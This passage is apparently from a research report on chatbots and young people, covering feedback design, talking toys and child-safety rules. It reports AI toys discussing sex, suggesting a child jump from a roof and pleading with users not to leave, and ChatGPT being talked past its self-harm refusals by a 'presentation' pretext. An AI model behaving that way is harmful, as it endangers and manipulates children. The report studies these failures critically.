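Amira's chatbot mostly asks questions, which are easy to ignore. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, compared ways of wording AI feedback over a semester. The 329 participants, university students aged 18 to 33 in a design and programming course, wrote study materials such as multiple-choice questions.

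One group received directive feedback, meaning instructions on what to change, often with better wording. Another received metacognitive feedback, meaning questions to help them examine their own thinking, such as "Could slight rewording enhance clarity for those unfamiliar with media queries?" A third received a mixture of the two. Students revised 12.1 percent of their drafts after metacognitive feedback, 21.1 percent after directive feedback and 27.5 percent after the mixture. The difference between the mixture and directive feedback was not significant, but both led to more revision than metacognitive feedback alone.

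The researchers suggest that students in the metacognitive group may have thought carefully and decided to keep their work. Those students spent about as long as the other groups between receiving the feedback and submitting, but the median was only about a minute, so they may equally have skimmed it. More revision did not produce better work. Final quality and students' confidence were about the same in all three groups, perhaps because most drafts were already good.

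For a draft apology, directive feedback would be "Take out 'always'", and metacognitive feedback would be "How might Josie hear the word 'always'?" Mixed feedback would point out the word, explain that it makes one evening sound like a habit, and let Amira choose a replacement. This seems the best starting point for a teenager who is upset and has little patience for open questions, but the trial doesn't show that it would make her better at apologising.

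Requiring users to choose which feedback to act on may help too. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared three ways of offering AI help to students who were drafting learning resources. When the help was optional, students did not use it for 99 percent of drafts. When the software asked them to choose, they picked at least one suggestion for 63 percent of drafts and went on to revise the most. A rehearsal chatbot could ask Amira to pick one thing to change before she tries again, instead of giving her a list.

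The software could also show Amira how much of the message is still her own. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had solved problems with an AI assistant saw a summary of what they had asked for and which steps they had worked through themselves. A bar showed where the finished problem fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". Such feedback reduced how much work people handed over. If the bar for Amira's apology reached "Mostly the assistant", she would at least know that the chatbot had written most of what she sent.

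### Reflection at school

Schools have tried a similar but less emotional use of chatbots, coaching pupils in how to study. The aim is self-regulated learning, in which students plan their own work, notice whether it is going well and change their approach if it isn't. The German policy paper *KI in der Bildung* (Fütterer, Steinhäuser et al., 2026) compares an AI that does the task to an exoskeleton, which lifts the weight but builds no muscle. A learning coach would explain how to train, so that the pupil can eventually do the task alone.

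*Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026), published in Educational Psychology Review, reports a randomised trial with 371 pupils in grades 7 to 9. Some AI prompts asked pupils to reflect on how the material was useful to them, and others encouraged particular learning strategies. The benefit came mainly from the prompts about usefulness, which helped prevent a decline in how useful pupils found the material. This is a modest result, because valuing a topic may lead a pupil to work harder but does not mean the pupil can organise that work without the AI.

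Many pupils did not want to use AI for learning strategies that take effort and expected it to give them the solutions. In a separate school project in Baden-Württemberg, pupils usually ended the conversation after a single answer. The exchange with Amira needs at least six replies, so some teenagers would probably ask "what should I text her", copy the result and leave. Others might stay longer because they care more about losing a friend than about completing a worksheet.

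*Designing Emotionally Intelligent Generative AI* (Diordiev, Stenberdt and Makransky, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 144 high school students were randomly assigned to a chatbot that supported self-regulated learning, one that also gave emotional support, or ChatGPT. Knowledge rose in all three groups. By a follow-up test, it had fallen significantly only in the ChatGPT group. This is encouraging, but a significant fall in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differed from each other.

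Only the chatbot that offered emotional support made the lesson significantly more enjoyable and less boring than ChatGPT did, but both specialised chatbots were better than ChatGPT at getting students to regulate their own learning during the task. A rehearsal chatbot can therefore probably offer emotional support and still serve its purpose. Because the study was about learning, it can't show whether that support would also bring a lonely student back for company.

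*Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* combined 35 studies and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. The effect was stronger during the task, at 0.57 standard deviations. Students are most likely to have the support available at that stage, so the result leaves open how much of the benefit they keep without it.

### An app designed by clinicians

Apps that clinicians design for young people usually have a narrower purpose than companion chatbots. *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions*, an article published by The Reporter for Kids and written by two researchers at Deakin University in Australia, describes a study of more than 10,000 teenagers who used a conversational app designed by clinical psychologists, coaches and engineers. Using the app was associated with increased wellbeing over four months.

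This correlation doesn't show that the app helped, because teenagers who started using it at a low point might have recovered anyway. Unhappy users may also be the first to stop answering questions, which can raise the average even if nobody's wellbeing changes. With 10,000 teenagers, a trial that made a randomly chosen half wait four months for the app could detect even a small benefit.

The app was also less human-like than today's companions, according to the article. The results are therefore weak evidence about Character.AI, and somewhat more relevant to a plain chatbot that guides a teenager through a few steps. The results don't show whether the users got on better with their friends.

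### What a teenager learns from making up

In The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, Thao Ha and her co-authors argue that teenagers learn relationship skills mainly through their own relationships. According to ASU News, these skills are managing emotions, resolving conflicts, seeing another person's perspective and setting boundaries. Teenagers usually develop them in emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family, which Ha calls "little building blocks".

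Without a chatbot, Amira might send the angry message, get an angry reply and avoid Josie for two days. One of them might then apologise, and Amira would learn that Josie's silence meant embarrassment, that the word "always" made things worse, and that a friendship can survive a bad week. If a chatbot tells her that evening that she is right to be hurt, she may feel well enough to do nothing. The teenagers who advised Ha's team gave a similar example of people seeking a chatbot's validation after arguing with a partner.

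This is the relational displacement that Ha's group warns about. The group also argues that learning to expect constant validation, which it calls maladaptive relational learning, could over time make young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. Susana Ortega, one of the high school students who co-wrote the article, said that "if you're given full satisfaction on everything, you don't have learning experience".

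The argument resembles the case for effort in maths, but a failed apology can do much more harm than a wrong answer in algebra. It can end a friendship and teach a teenager to avoid the next difficult conversation. Struggling with these conversations is useful only if it sometimes leads to repair. A rehearsal that makes Amira's first sentence less hurtful could therefore give her more experience of making up, as long as she still has to deal with whatever Josie says next.

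Even a good rehearsal with a chatbot might replace a conversation that would have brought Amira closer to someone. Before chatbots, she might have asked her sister or another friend what to do. Ha's young advisers noticed the same loss with homework, when students ask an AI instead of a classmate. The plan to involve Amira's sister helps a little, but only if things go badly. A more carefully designed chatbot would ask at the beginning whether there is someone she would like to talk to first.

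Ha's group suggests that well-designed AI could support young people's self-reflection and direct them towards other people, which is close to the design described here. The group does not want to keep teenagers away from AI altogether.

### When a real conversation is too hard to start with

Unlike Amira, a boy who has barely spoken to a classmate since September has no friend to make up with and no sister to ask, so telling him to learn from real disagreements is not much use. He may need to begin with something easier. Therapists often treat social anxiety this way, helping a person face a series of feared situations, starting with the least frightening.

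The boy could practise the first steps with a chatbot. He might rehearse asking which page the homework is on, first by typing and then aloud, and ask a classmate the next morning. Later he could rehearse joining a conversation, including what to do if nobody answers. Teenagers who live in remote areas, have a disability or can't get counselling may have no human coach to practise with.

He may never move past the easy step. Each rehearsal calms him and feels like progress, but the classroom still frightens him. If he practises the same sentence for six weeks without saying it to anyone, the chatbot has become a way to avoid people. The chatbot should therefore limit repeated rehearsals, make the practice gradually harder and, each time, agree with him on a small task to try with another person. If he can't manage the task, the chatbot should make it smaller instead of treating him as a failure.

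Texting an unfamiliar student worked better than texting a chatbot in the Canadian trial. As an easier step, a shy pupil could therefore message a patient older student and use the chatbot only to prepare the first message.

### Testing behaviour after the chatbot is gone

Fan counts the trials by Kumar and by Alsaiari among the strongest evidence that an AI's design affects what people can do alone. Neither quite meets Fan's standard of a delayed test without the AI. Kumar's participants wrote their later replies without live help, but within minutes of the feedback. Alsaiari's trial measured only whether students revised their current draft.

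The equivalent test for a rehearsal chatbot is a new disagreement with a real person. Researchers could randomly assign schools to give pupils a rehearsal chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or a short course on listening. They would assign whole schools rather than individual pupils because friends in the same class would share the app. After eight weeks, they would remove both chatbots. Three months later, they could record pairs of friends discussing something they disagree about and have observers rate the conversations without knowing which group each pair was in.

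The friend's account matters as much as the user's, since Kumar's participants were poor judges of how they came across. The researchers should ask friends whether they felt heard and whether they and the user made up after their last quarrel. They should also record what pupils do, such as how many people they talked to in the past week, how many difficult conversations they put off, and whom they asked for advice. An intention-to-treat analysis would include the pupils who copied one message and left.

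Greater confidence alone would not show that practising with a chatbot had helped pupils. They might feel readier to talk to friends but do so less often, in which case the chatbot would have displaced the learning it was supposed to support. They might also come to need a rehearsal before every awkward message, which would be a new kind of dependence.

Ha is leading a study that will supply some of the missing observations. Her team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months, using data that the teenagers agree to share from their phones. Because both partners take part, the researchers can see more than one side of a relationship. But the teenagers will choose how they use AI, so the study can more easily show when chatbot use comes before trouble or repair than whether it causes either.

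## Younger children: story partners and talking toys

Children under about 11 are less sure than teenagers what a machine is, and an adult usually decides which ones they can use. For example, an adult might buy a four-year-old a talking rabbit, connect it to the internet and leave it in the child's bedroom, while a 14-year-old can install a companion app in a minute without telling anybody.

There is fairly good short-term evidence that a machine can help young children understand a story by asking them questions about it. There is much less evidence on toys that talk about anything, and most of it comes from adults testing the toys.

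### What young children think a talking toy is

The psychologist Jean Piaget reported in the 1920s that young children may call the sun or a rolling bicycle alive because it moves, and that they don't reserve the word for animals and plants until around age 11 or 12. Later researchers found that preschoolers make fewer such mistakes about familiar things. A talking toy is harder to classify than a bicycle because it answers questions and may use the child's name, but doesn't eat or grow.

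*How Children Learn with AI* cites a study by Lee and Jeon (2022) in which most children saw a voice agent as a mixture of human and machine. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study in which young children designed and tested AI toys, cites earlier findings that children attribute intelligence, personality and social qualities to talking programs. Speech and a physical body also affect how children see a device, so a talking plush animal may seem more like a person than the same words on a screen.

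A child can give different answers about whether a toy is alive, has feelings or can be a friend. Many six-year-olds know that their teddy bear isn't alive and call it a friend anyway. As children grow up, their answer about whether it's alive probably changes most. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review, groups children by Piaget's stages of thinking, with new stages starting at about 7 and 11. Those ages are only a rough guide to when a child stops believing that a toy cares. Even the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt closer to the chatbot that claimed to care.

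Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) goes further and states that children aged five and under cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people. The organisation did not test this with children, and Lee and Jeon's finding suggests that the claim is too simple. Young children seem more likely to be confused about affection than about whether an AI is a person. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media describes "magical thinking" at this age as normal and healthy with ordinary toys. A girl who imagines that her bear is sad can end the sadness whenever she likes. If a talking bear tells her that it is sad, she may feel responsible for cheering it up.

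### Questions during a story

Adults who read to children often stop to ask what is happening and respond to the answer, a practice called dialogic reading. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Ying Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a conversational agent, a program that listens and speaks, could do the same. The researchers randomly assigned 117 children, aged three to six, to hear a story read by either the agent or an adult, with or without questions. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the reader.

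According to *Conversational agents for dialogic reading*, the study's published dataset, the researchers tested the children's vocabulary beforehand and their understanding of the story afterwards, and filmed the readings to analyse how engaged the children were. Questions from the agent improved comprehension, much as an adult's did. They also led children to talk more about the story and less about other things, which the researchers think is why the children understood more.

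With about 29 children in each group, a simple comparison of the agent's questions with the adult's would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The agent could therefore have been somewhat worse than the adult without the study detecting it. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, a related experiment with 90 children of the same ages, an agent on a smart speaker also supported comprehension as well as an adult did, although the children talked differently to the two partners.

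*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, by a separate team (Cheng, Yin and colleagues), also compared a chatbot with a person, with and without dialogic reading. The 148 children lived in Beijing, were almost six on average and came from families with fewer resources. The chatbot's support was comparable to the person's and improved both comprehension and word learning, but the gain in comprehension depended on the child's language skills, as the title indicates. Children who are behind in language may still need a person, who can notice when they look puzzled and explain the sentence again.

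Television can use the same method. A presenter on an ordinary children's programme may ask a question, pause and say "That's right!" even if the child at home has answered wrongly or left the room. An AI agent can respond to what the child said. *Different but complementary* (Xu, 2024), an overview of this research, cites another paper from Xu's team that found AI improved children's science learning from television shows.

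### Why a story partner differs from an open-ended toy

An agent reading a story about a fox that hides under a bed during a storm might ask the child why the fox is hiding. If the child says "thunder", the agent confirms the answer and reads on. If the child gives an unrelated answer, such as that the fox wants sausages, the agent can ask whether the fox looks hungry or frightened. The designers know the story, so they can predict most answers and check the agent's replies in advance. The conversation ends with the story, and a short test can then show whether the activity worked.

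A script alone doesn't make a toy educational. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold from 2015, answered children by choosing from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. It could bring up details from a conversation weeks later, but it had no particular lesson to finish. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), a toy safety report by the American consumer group PIRG, contrasts it with today's AI toys, which generate new replies to almost any question. Most of these newer toys have neither a script nor a particular lesson to finish.

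Companies that make AI toys add instructions and filters, but these are harder to check than a list of prewritten lines because nobody can read every possible conversation beforehand. PIRG's researchers found that a teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, tended to redirect short questions about adult topics. But in conversations lasting up to an hour, it discussed sex in detail and introduced new sexual ideas itself. OpenAI lets toy companies build products for young children on its models, although ChatGPT's minimum age is 13.

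The story experiments only weakly support the educational claims on a talking toy's box, because they tested questions about a particular story rather than long, open-ended conversation. A toy company could run a similar trial, comparing a toy that stops to talk during a story with the same toy reading the same story straight through.

### Affection, sadness and saying goodbye

The closest observations of very young children come from a University of Cambridge project on toys and early development, which published its findings in March 2026. The researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio, at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. They chose areas with high levels of disadvantage, and kept the study small so they could examine the play in detail.

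Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek with it. The toy often responded badly, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. It sometimes confused a parent's voice with the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. A silent toy bear would have been a better partner for this game because the child could have decided what the present was and how much the bear liked it.

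Consumer and child-safety groups have tested more toys, but with adults posing as children. PIRG bought four in 2025 and could fully test three: Kumma, the Miko 3 robot and a plush rocket from Curio called Grok, which is unrelated to the AI model of that name. Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, the stuffed dinosaur Bondu and Curio's alien Grem, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13.

| Situation | Toy | Speaker | Response | Reported by |
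|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I love you" | Gabbo | Five-year-old | "Please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided" | University of Cambridge |
| Says "I love you" | Miko 3 | Adult tester | Said that their chats "make me so happy" | Common Sense Media |
| Says "I'm sad" | Gabbo | Three-year-old | "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot" | University of Cambridge |
| Mentions self-harm | Bondu | Adult tester | Replied appropriately and alerted parents, but later discussed hazardous chemicals without an alert | Common Sense Media |
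| Says they are leaving | Miko 3 | Adult tester | "Oh, no. I really enjoy being with you" | NYPIRG |
| Says they are leaving | Grok | Adult tester | "Oh, no. Bummer", then suggested doing something together | NYPIRG |
| Says they are leaving | Kumma | Adult tester | "That's ok", with a reminder that it was always there | NYPIRG |
| Stops answering | Bondu | Adult tester | Sent several messages to restart the chat | Common Sense Media |

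Gabbo and Miko 3 made opposite mistakes in responding to expressions of love. Gabbo's reply reads like a content filter warning, and a five-year-old could easily take it as a rejection. Miko 3 claims a feeling it does not have. A toy might do better to thank the child, say it is only a toy, and ask who else they love.

Gabbo responded poorly to "I'm sad" partly because it misheard the child. Young children pronounce words unclearly and interrupt, so toys will often mishear them. The Cambridge researchers worry that a child who confides in a toy instead of an adult may get comfort from neither. When a toy detects that it may have misheard a child, it could at least ask the child to tell a grown-up.

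Several of the goodbyes resemble those De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps for adults. When a PIRG researcher asked how Miko would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away." It also gave users virtual gems for playing every day. When told "I want to play with my friends", it sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether the company intended this. It may have been a fault, since Miko also misheard commands and played unwanted songs at other times, but a child might well stay to watch either way.

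Of the three toys, Kumma had the most relaxed goodbye but by far the worst sexual content. A toy that passes a test for inappropriate topics may still make it hard for a child to stop playing, so testers need to check for both problems.

Common Sense Media found that 27 percent of the toys' responses in its tests were inappropriate for children. Its testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary play. The organisation contrasts this with its poll, in which 4 percent of parents said their child's AI toy had said something inappropriate, but a share of responses can't be compared directly with a share of parents. Parents' reports also probably miss some problems, because a third of parents whose children used these toys weren't sure what the toys had said.

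A single reply can still reveal a serious fault. A tester using an account for an eight-year-old told Miko 3 that they liked jumping from their bunk and asked where else they could jump from. Its suggestions included "your roof, or a window". A company needs to fix that even if it happens only once in ten thousand conversations.

### What companies changed after the tests

FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG's first report and changed the bear following an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). PIRG tested seven toys a year later. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo, which sells a plastic rabbit for children as young as three, had also promised a review, but its rabbit again gave sexually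 explicit answers. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives.

Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that PIRG's researchers found Miko 3 less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, and that its chatbot could be switched off entirely. This is encouraging because it shows that a company can change this behaviour without withdrawing the product. However, the researchers did not measure whether children found it easier to stop.

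In December 2026 Amazon removed many AI toys from its site, including Miko's and Curio's, and said brands must get approval before selling AI toys there. Companion products for adults remained on sale. California and New York have passed temporary bans on selling some AI toys for children.

### What nobody has measured about dependence

The Cambridge children's hugs are evidence of affection, but not of dependence. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that the hugs may simply reflect vivid imaginations. The researchers watched each child play with one toy for a short time. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), another small study of children with a Curio toy, was similarly limited by brief contact, few participants and the presence of adults. It calls for research that follows children over repeated use. The product tests by adults can show that a toy says it will miss its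 owner, but not how a four-year-old responds.

Dependence is also harder to recognise at this age. A toddler may be just as upset at losing an ordinary stuffed animal, so distress at losing an AI toy doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Parents also control much of the access, so use can be low even when a child wants to talk to the toy all day. In Common Sense Media's poll, 79 percent of parents were concerned about difficulty setting limits on AI toys, but that reflects their expectations as much as what happens at home. Parents can't always rely on the toy's records either. Miko's weekly report showed 19 minutes of use when PIRG's researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

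Miko 3's chatbot can be switched off, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could recruit families who already own the robot and randomly choose half to switch off the chatbot for a month, leaving the games and stories on. Parents would record how often their child protested at the end of play, how long the child played with other children, and whom the child went to when hurt or upset. The two groups would then swap, so researchers could compare each child's behavior with and without the chatbot.

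## Reminders, time limits, age checks and referral to people

A parent can switch off Miko 3's chatbot entirely, but most safeguards for teenagers leave the chatbot on and try to change how teenagers use it, by interrupting long conversations, limiting time, involving a parent or offering a helpline. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, counts 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and warns that such policies are largely untested. California has some of the most detailed rules. SB 243 already applies, and most of SB 1119, a stricter law, takes effect in July 2027.

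### Reminders that the chatbot is not a person

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them, and remind them at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Google also sends periodic reminders to users under 18, according to JCOTS.

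A reminder that a chatbot is an AI is most useful to someone who doesn't know that. Many teenagers with a favourite character already know, and some of the Reddit posts show that knowing doesn't always prevent attachment.

Some researchers think reminders could make things worse. An article in MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news site, notes that people who know a chatbot is artificial still tell it very personal things, and that sharing such details tends to strengthen attachment. Repeated reminders could also sadden people who get comfort from a companion and wish it were human. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius says in The Independent that it would be a mistake to assume mandatory reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

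The argument about sadness is more convincing than the one about confiding, because the fact that people confide in chatbots they know are artificial doesn't show that reminders make them confide more. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius's colleague Campos-Castillo gives the most serious warning, that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. She cites a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. The case shows how dangerous a bond with a chatbot can become, but not what effect a reminder would have had. The researchers expect the risk to depend on the conversation and to be highest for lonely users.

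Kim and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that people can feel less close to a chatbot when it says it has no feelings, but their chatbot said this within a sympathetic reply. A pop-up that interrupts a teenager who is describing a bad day might feel like a rejection.

Companies could fairly easily test the timing of reminders by randomly assigning users to see one at the start of a conversation, every 30 minutes or only after three hours. They could then compare how sad the users felt, how much they disclosed and whether they contacted another person. SB 1119 would allow such a test because it requires the notice to recur "periodically during extended interactions" without fixing an interval. Until someone runs one, it seems safer to show the reminder at the start and, if it has to appear during a painful conversation, to mention people the teenager could talk to.

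### Break prompts and time limits

Under SB 243, the three-hour reminder must also suggest a break. A teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes before bed won't see it. Someone who uses the app for twenty minutes at a time, ten times a day, may not see it either, depending on how the company defines a continuing conversation. Users who see the reminder can dismiss it.

SB 1119 replaces the prompt with stronger limits. According to the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, a child's session with a companion chatbot will end after one hour by default. The daily limit will be two hours across all of one company's companion chatbots. Push notifications will also be off by default. Only a parent can change these settings, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

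The limits apply to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches two hours on one app can open another. They also apply regardless of what the child is doing. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is *capable* of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, which could cover a general-purpose chatbot. A student revising chemistry with one could then be cut off after an hour unless a parent had raised the limit.

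Trials with adults give little support for any particular time limit. Fréget and colleagues found that loneliness increased after they asked people to have as little as one personal conversation a day with a chatbot. If some of the harm comes from the kind of conversation, a teenager could stay well within the Californian limit and still be affected. The limit is more likely to help the teenagers who described on Reddit how they gave up lessons and sleep.

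A curfew may protect sleep better than a daily time limit. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes "quiet hours", when parents can block a teenager from using ChatGPT. A 14-year-old would have to stop during those hours even with an hour of a daily limit left at 1 a.m. A trial could give some families quiet hours and others a daily limit, then record sleep and total chatbot use across all apps. Counting only one app would miss use that moved to others, making both measures look more effective than they are.

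### Working out who is under 18

Protections for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one.

As a second check, OpenAI uses a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers the age the user gave, how old the account is, when the user is active and how their use changes over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses. Someone who claims to be 25 but asks about algebra homework every weekday at 4 p.m. might therefore be given the teenage version, but the model might also mistake a parent helping with homework for a teenager.

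An adult in this position can send a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. When the age estimate from OpenAI's system is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage protections.

The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age-detection system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would put about 12 million young people in the adult version. The rate may have changed since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly placed in the teenage version and felt that proving their age invaded their privacy.

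Any system that guesses ages has to balance missing teenagers against wrongly flagging adults, because reducing one mistake usually increases the other. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 12 percent. If 200 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers and the system misses 12 percent of them, 24 teenagers get the adult version. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 800 adults, that affects 40 people. OpenAI could perhaps halve the number of missed teenagers to 12 by making the system more cautious. But if that doubled the number of wrongly flagged adults to 80, it would inconvenience more than three extra adults for each extra teenager it protected. Restricting flirtation and graphic violence for a few million adults seems justified if they can easily correct the mistake, though some will reasonably object to sending a photo.

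The system also mainly distinguishes between adults and people under 18. An 11-year-old caught pretending to be an adult would probably be given a version designed for 13- to 17-year-olds.

The device could provide the age instead. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, proposes that parents mark a phone or tablet once as a child's device and that apps check for the mark, so chatbot companies would not need to collect more personal information. California has chosen a similar approach, in which apps request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. The approach could fail on a shared family tablet, or on an old phone that still has a parent's age in its settings. Under SB 1119, a company that does not want to determine ages can give every user the children's protections.

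### Parental controls

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours or turn off memory, voice and image generation. If the teenager unlinks the account, OpenAI notifies the parent.

But a teenager can avoid parental controls without unlinking their account. Consumer Reports notes that they can open a second account with another email address, use ChatGPT without logging in, or word a request to get around the model's restrictions. Age prediction may eventually identify the second account as a teenager's, but the parent's settings wouldn't apply to it.

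Parental controls also do nothing in families that never set them up. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment of OpenAI's teenage version, explains that teenagers without a linked parent still get the general protections, but nobody receives alerts about them and they have to set any quiet hours themselves. This group may include many of the teenagers who most need help. A teenager who barely speaks to a parent, for example, is unlikely to accept that parent's invitation to link accounts.

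Parents may also have to learn a different set of controls for every app. People JCOTS interviewed said some of the features don't work well for parents. To address this, SB 1119 requires companies to test their controls on representative groups of children and parents by 2028, and to actively promote those controls. Protective defaults probably matter more, because they also cover the children of parents who never open the settings.

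### Alerting parents without exposing everything

If a 15-year-old with a linked account tells ChatGPT that they don't want to be alive, OpenAI's software flags the conversation and a small team of trained people reviews it. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent can't read the chat, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reports that the alert should tell them enough to start a conversation while respecting the teenager's privacy.

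Human review should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time. In an earlier test by Common Sense Media, alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours later, too late to help in an emergency. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, which it considers better than staying silent.

That is probably right when a life may be at risk, but privacy is part of the reason some young people turn to a chatbot. Most of those in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A teenager who expects an alert may write less openly, or move to an app that sends none. An alert could also put someone in danger, for example if a girl is desperate because her father hits her and the alert goes to his linked account.

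SB 1119 addresses some of these problems by requiring companies to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, and to tell them when it happens. Companies must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Software that checks only for signs of self-harm could easily miss the girl's reference to her father, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

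Alerts are easier to justify in an emergency than as routine supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced additional notifications about eating disorders, which often develop over months, so there is no obvious moment for the company to intervene. Meta goes further by letting parents see which topics their teenagers discuss with its AI. Seeing that a son has been talking about relationships tells a parent little that would help him, and he may stop asking if he knows his parents can see the topic. For worries short of an emergency, a chatbot could instead ask the teenager which adult they would be willing to tell and help them write the first message.

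### Referral after signs of self-harm

Companies can refer users to a crisis service, such as a helpline, even when no parent is linked to the account. Under SB 243, companies can offer companion chatbots only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service.

Referring a young person to a crisis line does not protect them if the chatbot then gives harmful advice. In August 2025, before OpenAI introduced its current safeguards, Education Week (2025) reported on researchers who had posed as teenagers. ChatGPT recommended crisis lines, but in one case it also gave harmful advice about self-harm within two minutes. The researchers got around its refusals by saying the information was for a presentation. Companies therefore need to test whole conversations, including what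 the chatbot says after it gives a helpline number.

SB 1119 adds a duty for a company that decides a child is in credible and imminent danger. It must either notify a linked parent or make it easy for the child to connect directly to the American crisis line 988 or a similar service. News coverage, such as *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), describes this choice as a requirement to alert parents. Once a company knows from the conversations that a child has seriously harmed themselves, it must notify a parent if practicable.

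A button that connects users directly to a crisis counsellor is likely to work better than a phone number on the screen, since a frightened teenager may not copy the number and call. But some won't press the button either. From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they have made. That count could rise because more users are in distress, because more people use the app or because the software has become more sensitive to signs of distress. It won't show whether anyone reached a counsellor. Companies could also count how many people pressed the button and, with consent, ask them a few days later whether they had talked to somebody.

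### What companies have restricted

Companies have chosen different restrictions for minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 and now runs their accounts on a separate, more conservative model. Google doesn't let Gemini act as a companion to minors, simulate intimacy or say that it has needs, and children under 13 can use it only through an account that a parent manages. Meta has announced settings that let parents block particular AI characters or turn off all chats with characters.

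If one company ends companion chat, teenagers may still keep the habit. Some of the teenagers on Reddit lost interest when Character.AI's filters made its characters dull, but others might rebuild a favourite character on a general-purpose chatbot or move to an app with fewer safeguards. Character.AI's figures could show how much less time minors spend there, but only a survey of the same teenagers before and after the change would show whether they spent that time with friends, on another chatbot or sleeping.

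OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but has changed the version they get. It includes break reminders and is meant to avoid using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence. When a student seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" directs them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions. Students or parents can also set study hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

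OpenAI says its early evaluation found promising gains in student performance, but the announcement gives no figures. Trials of other guarded tutors are reason for caution. GPT Tutor prevented the harm from copying but didn't improve exam scores, and most students in the Tennessee trial rarely wrote to Khanmigo. Study hours could help by making the guarded version the default while students are studying, but a student who only wants an answer can still get it from another company's chatbot.

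OpenAI and the Californian lawmakers differ mainly over memory. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory lets students continue long projects and helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. Both are real benefits, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory also made adults slightly more inclined to see the AI as a friend. Under SB 1119, memory is off by default for under-16s, with exceptions for safety and for preferences such as educational settings. Companies can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures. This seems a sensible compromise, since a tutor needs to remember a student's misunderstandings, such as confusing grams with moles, but has no need to bring up personal matters like a recent breakup.

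### Laws on disclosure, design and access

Laws can require chatbots to show disclosures, restrict how companies design them, or restrict who can use them. Disclosure rules are the easiest to comply with, and they don't change the features that make the product attractive.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | What it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
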